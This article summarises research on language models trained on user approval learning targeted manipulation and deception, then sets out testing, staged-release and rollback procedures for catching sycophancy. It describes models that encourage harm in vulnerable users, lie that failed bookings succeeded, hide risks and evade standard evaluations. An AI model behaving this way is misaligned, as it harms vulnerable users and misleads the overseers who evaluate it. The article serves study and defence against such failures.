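It is easy to notice when a model flatters everyone. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training on users' approval can also produce harmful behaviour towards only a few people, which is harder to notice.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model already trained to be safe, and used other language models to play the users and rate the answers. In each round, they selected the highest-rated sixteenth and the lowest-rated sixteenth of the conversations. They then trained the model to make answers like those in the top group more likely and answers like those in the bottom group less likely. They did this with KTO, a method that needs examples marked good or bad but doesn't need them in pairs. The conversations came from four settings.

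| Setting | What users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talks | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage violence, drug use or theft |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing about an error | To say that a failed booking had succeeded |
| Advice on a risky activity | Having tried it and enjoyed it | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

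The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. At first, every simulated user rewarded it, which is unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding harmful encouragement and the rest rewarding good advice. The model received a short profile of each user, and the profiles of the 2% suggested that those users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while treating the others properly. This still happened when the profiles did not mention gullibility. Paid annotators are harder to target, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer.

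Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the problem. Even when all users had rewarded harmful answers, the trained models often did no worse than the original, and when only 2% of users had, there was no difference.

The researchers then tried mixing standard safety examples into the training data. This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. It also improved the models' scores on the standard tests, so the models looked safer than they were. The researchers also tried using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such bad weather.

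Williams and colleagues chose situations in which harmful answers earned the best ratings, and their experiments included no real users, so the results don't show how often training produces harmful behaviour in practice. They show only that a small share of users can be enough to cause it. The researchers found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Later cases at Meta and OpenAI confirmed that training on real users' approval can distort a chatbot's behaviour, though neither showed a model singling out vulnerable people.

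### Tests before release

These cases suggest a procedure for releasing updates. The thresholds below are for an imaginary chatbot whose current version is sycophantic in 5% of test conversations, and whose developer will accept a rise of at most one percentage point.

The developer needs a fixed set of test prompts that never enters the training data. With 10,000 prompts, the margin of error for the difference in failure rate between two versions is about 0.6 percentage points. To be confident that the true rise is below 1 point, the developer should release the update only if the measured rise is below 0.4 points. This rule is stricter than blocking only updates that show a statistically significant rise. With 200 prompts, that weaker check would let through an update whose measured failure rate rose from 5% to 9%.

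The cause of the remaining failures can also be hard to see from a low average. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that models with similar overall rates failed for different reasons. The Llama model mostly gave in to pressure because it didn't know the answer, while the Qwen model often knew the answer and abandoned it. The developer should therefore first ask each question neutrally, to see whether the model knows the answer, and then apply pressure.

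Tests of whether a model gives in to users should keep up the pressure for several turns. In *SPINE* (2026), every model gave up correct positions more often as users kept pushing, even GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant of the commercial models. Tests should also use the settings that most people get. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, the company runs its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings for this reason.

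The developer needs two measures of variety. The first is the effective number of kinds of answer. The developer might hold back an update if this number falls by more than 10% on open-ended prompts, for example from 3.4 to below about 3.1. The second is how much the answer depends on the user's opinion, which follows from Vishwarupe and colleagues' point about models that agree with everyone. Suppose a chatbot endorses a policy to 80% of the users who say they support it and 30% of those who say they oppose it. The 50-point gap shows how much the chatbot adapts its answer to the user. An update that widens the gap makes the chatbot more sycophantic, even if the overall mix of answers stays the same.

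It also helps to count simple things that the reward doesn't directly measure, such as edits, questions, refusals and goodbyes. Counting edits revealed Composer's second problem, and counting uses of "bye" revealed the problem at Meta.

Finally, the developer must test all the changes in an update together. Three changes, like the memory, data and feedback changes in GPT-4o, make only eight combinations, so it's feasible to train and test each one. Ten changes make 1,024 combinations, so the developer can instead test the full combination and then remove one change at a time to find the cause of a problem.

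### Comparing with older versions

Quality can slowly decline over a series of updates even if each one passes a comparison with the version before it. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this "bio-creep", a term from drug trials. If each new drug only has to be almost as good as the last one approved, a series of approvals can end with a drug much worse than the first.

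A simulation of this used diagnostic software with two measures of quality: sensitivity, the share of ill patients it detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update passed if neither measure fell by more than 5 points and at least one improved. Each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated from one update to the next.

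| Updates | Change in sensitivity since the start | Change in specificity since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 | +1.25 |
| 2 | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| 10 | −6.25 | −6.25 |
| 20 | −12.5 | −12.5 |

Each of these updates is acceptable compared with the one before it, but the second is already unacceptable compared with the original, because it is worse on both measures.

Comparing only with the original version doesn't work either. If sensitivity has risen from 80% to 90%, an update that cuts it to 81% would still pass. Feng and colleagues therefore require an update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. They also limit the expected number of bad approvals. In their simulations, the limit is 0.2 in any 15 rounds. If this is divided equally among the rounds, a bad update can have at most about a 1.3% chance of passing. However, in a simulation where the quality of the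 proposed updates rose and fell, comparing only with the latest version gave better results on average, because good updates passed more easily.

A developer who releases a version every five hours produces about 34 a week and can't compare each one with all the others. The developer could reasonably keep the original, the best version so far and one from each month for comparison. A bad update could have only a 0.6% chance of passing under the same limit of 0.2 bad approvals a week.

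Old versions are a fair standard for accuracy and safety, but not for taste, since users may now want something different. Feng and colleagues also say that their method is unreliable if the ranking of the models keeps changing. Their guarantee depends on testing each update with data collected after the developer proposed it. So the developer needs new prompts for each update as well as the fixed set, which becomes less informative as the developer tunes successive updates to pass it.

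### Results by user group

If sycophancy rises from 5% to 20% among 2% of users and stays the same for everyone else, the overall rate rises by 0.3 points, which is within the 0.4-point limit. The developer therefore has to test important groups separately, such as teenagers, people in distress and speakers of less common languages. OpenAI published separate test results for users under 18 for the first time in August 2026.

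If reviewers find no harmful replies in 300 conversations from one group, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate in that group is below 1%. A random sample would need about 15,000 conversations to include 300 from a group that makes up 2% of users, so sampling each group directly takes much less reviewing. When the developer tests 20 groups, a 5% false-alarm rate means that one group will be wrongly flagged on average, so the developer should repeat a failed test on new prompts before blocking the update.

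Nobody knows in advance all the groups that a model might learn to treat differently. Williams and colleagues point out that harmful behaviour aimed at a few users shows up mainly in conversations like those used in training. Reviewers should therefore read a sample of the highest-rated answers, and the developer should run the new version on the training prompts as well as on general tests.

### Limits on one user's influence

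*LLM Hypnosis* reports that a single ordinary user's votes can cause lasting changes in a shared model. Filters for hostile trainers catch some of these votes, but a cap on each user's influence also limits users the filters miss.

Suppose 2,000 users give 10,000 ratings, and one user gives 500 of them, or 5%. If no one else gives more than ten, a cap of ten ratings per person would reduce this user's share to about 0.1%. The developer can apply the cap by sampling ten of the 500 ratings or by giving each of the 500 a fiftieth of the normal weight.

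A cap on each person's total feedback isn't enough for rare topics. If only one person asks about a small company, that person's ten ratings may be all the feedback the model gets about it. The developer could require ratings from at least 20 different people before feedback can change what the model says about a topic. One person can also open many accounts, so ratings from new accounts should count for less at first.

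### Releasing in stages

An update that passes these tests should reach a small, random share of users first. How many conversations this takes depends on how rare the problem is. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in some rate, each version needs roughly

number of conversations = 16 × average of the two rates / (difference between them)²

This works for rare events. For a problem that normally affects 0.1% of conversations, the formula gives these limits:

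| Conversations with each version | Smallest rise the test would usually detect |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | From 0.1% to 0.27% |
| 100,000 | From 0.1% to 0.14% |
| 1,000,000 | From 0.1% to 0.113% |

A first stage with 10,000 conversations would therefore catch only serious failures, and the developer needs the later stages to find smaller ones. Han and colleagues compared a million prompts for each version, and the 95% range for the 9.7% increase in hearts still ran from 0.7% to 19%. The true range is probably wider, because they treated every prompt as independent when several often come from the same person.

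Each stage must also last long enough for problems to appear. Composer's users usually react within an hour, but someone who follows bad advice may not regret it for weeks. Each stage should therefore include a survey of users some time after their conversations. Expert testers should also be able to stop the release at any stage.

### When to roll back

The developer should set the conditions for a rollback before the release, because good early results could make people reluctant to withdraw the update. The developer should withdraw it immediately after one confirmed case in which it caused severe harm, such as by encouraging a suicide. For less serious problems, the developer needs a numerical limit that accounts for repeated checks. If the developer checks a harmless update every day for 30 days, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false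 alarm is 79%.

Dividing the 5% by 30 brings the total chance of a false alarm back to about 5%. With 10,000 conversations a day for each version, the developer would then roll back if, on any single day, sycophancy was about 1 point higher in the new version than in the old one. A smaller rise wouldn't trigger this rule, but a lasting rise of 0.2 points would usually show up in the combined data after 30 days.

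Changing the system prompt is the fastest response, as it was for OpenAI, but it usually affects behaviour less than retraining does. To restore an old version quickly, the developer has to keep its checkpoint, system prompt and other settings ready to use. The old version may have problems too. According to The Decoder, the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. The developer should therefore run the new tests on old checkpoints as well and restore the best one, which may not be the latest.

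A developer who discovers a problem after 34 quick releases can find which one introduced it by testing the middle version, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. This takes at most six tests if the problem persisted once it appeared.

The developer also has to remove the feedback that caused the problem. If the training data still contains thousands of thumbs-up ratings for flattering answers, and the reward model still scores those answers highly, the next update will probably make the system flatter users again.
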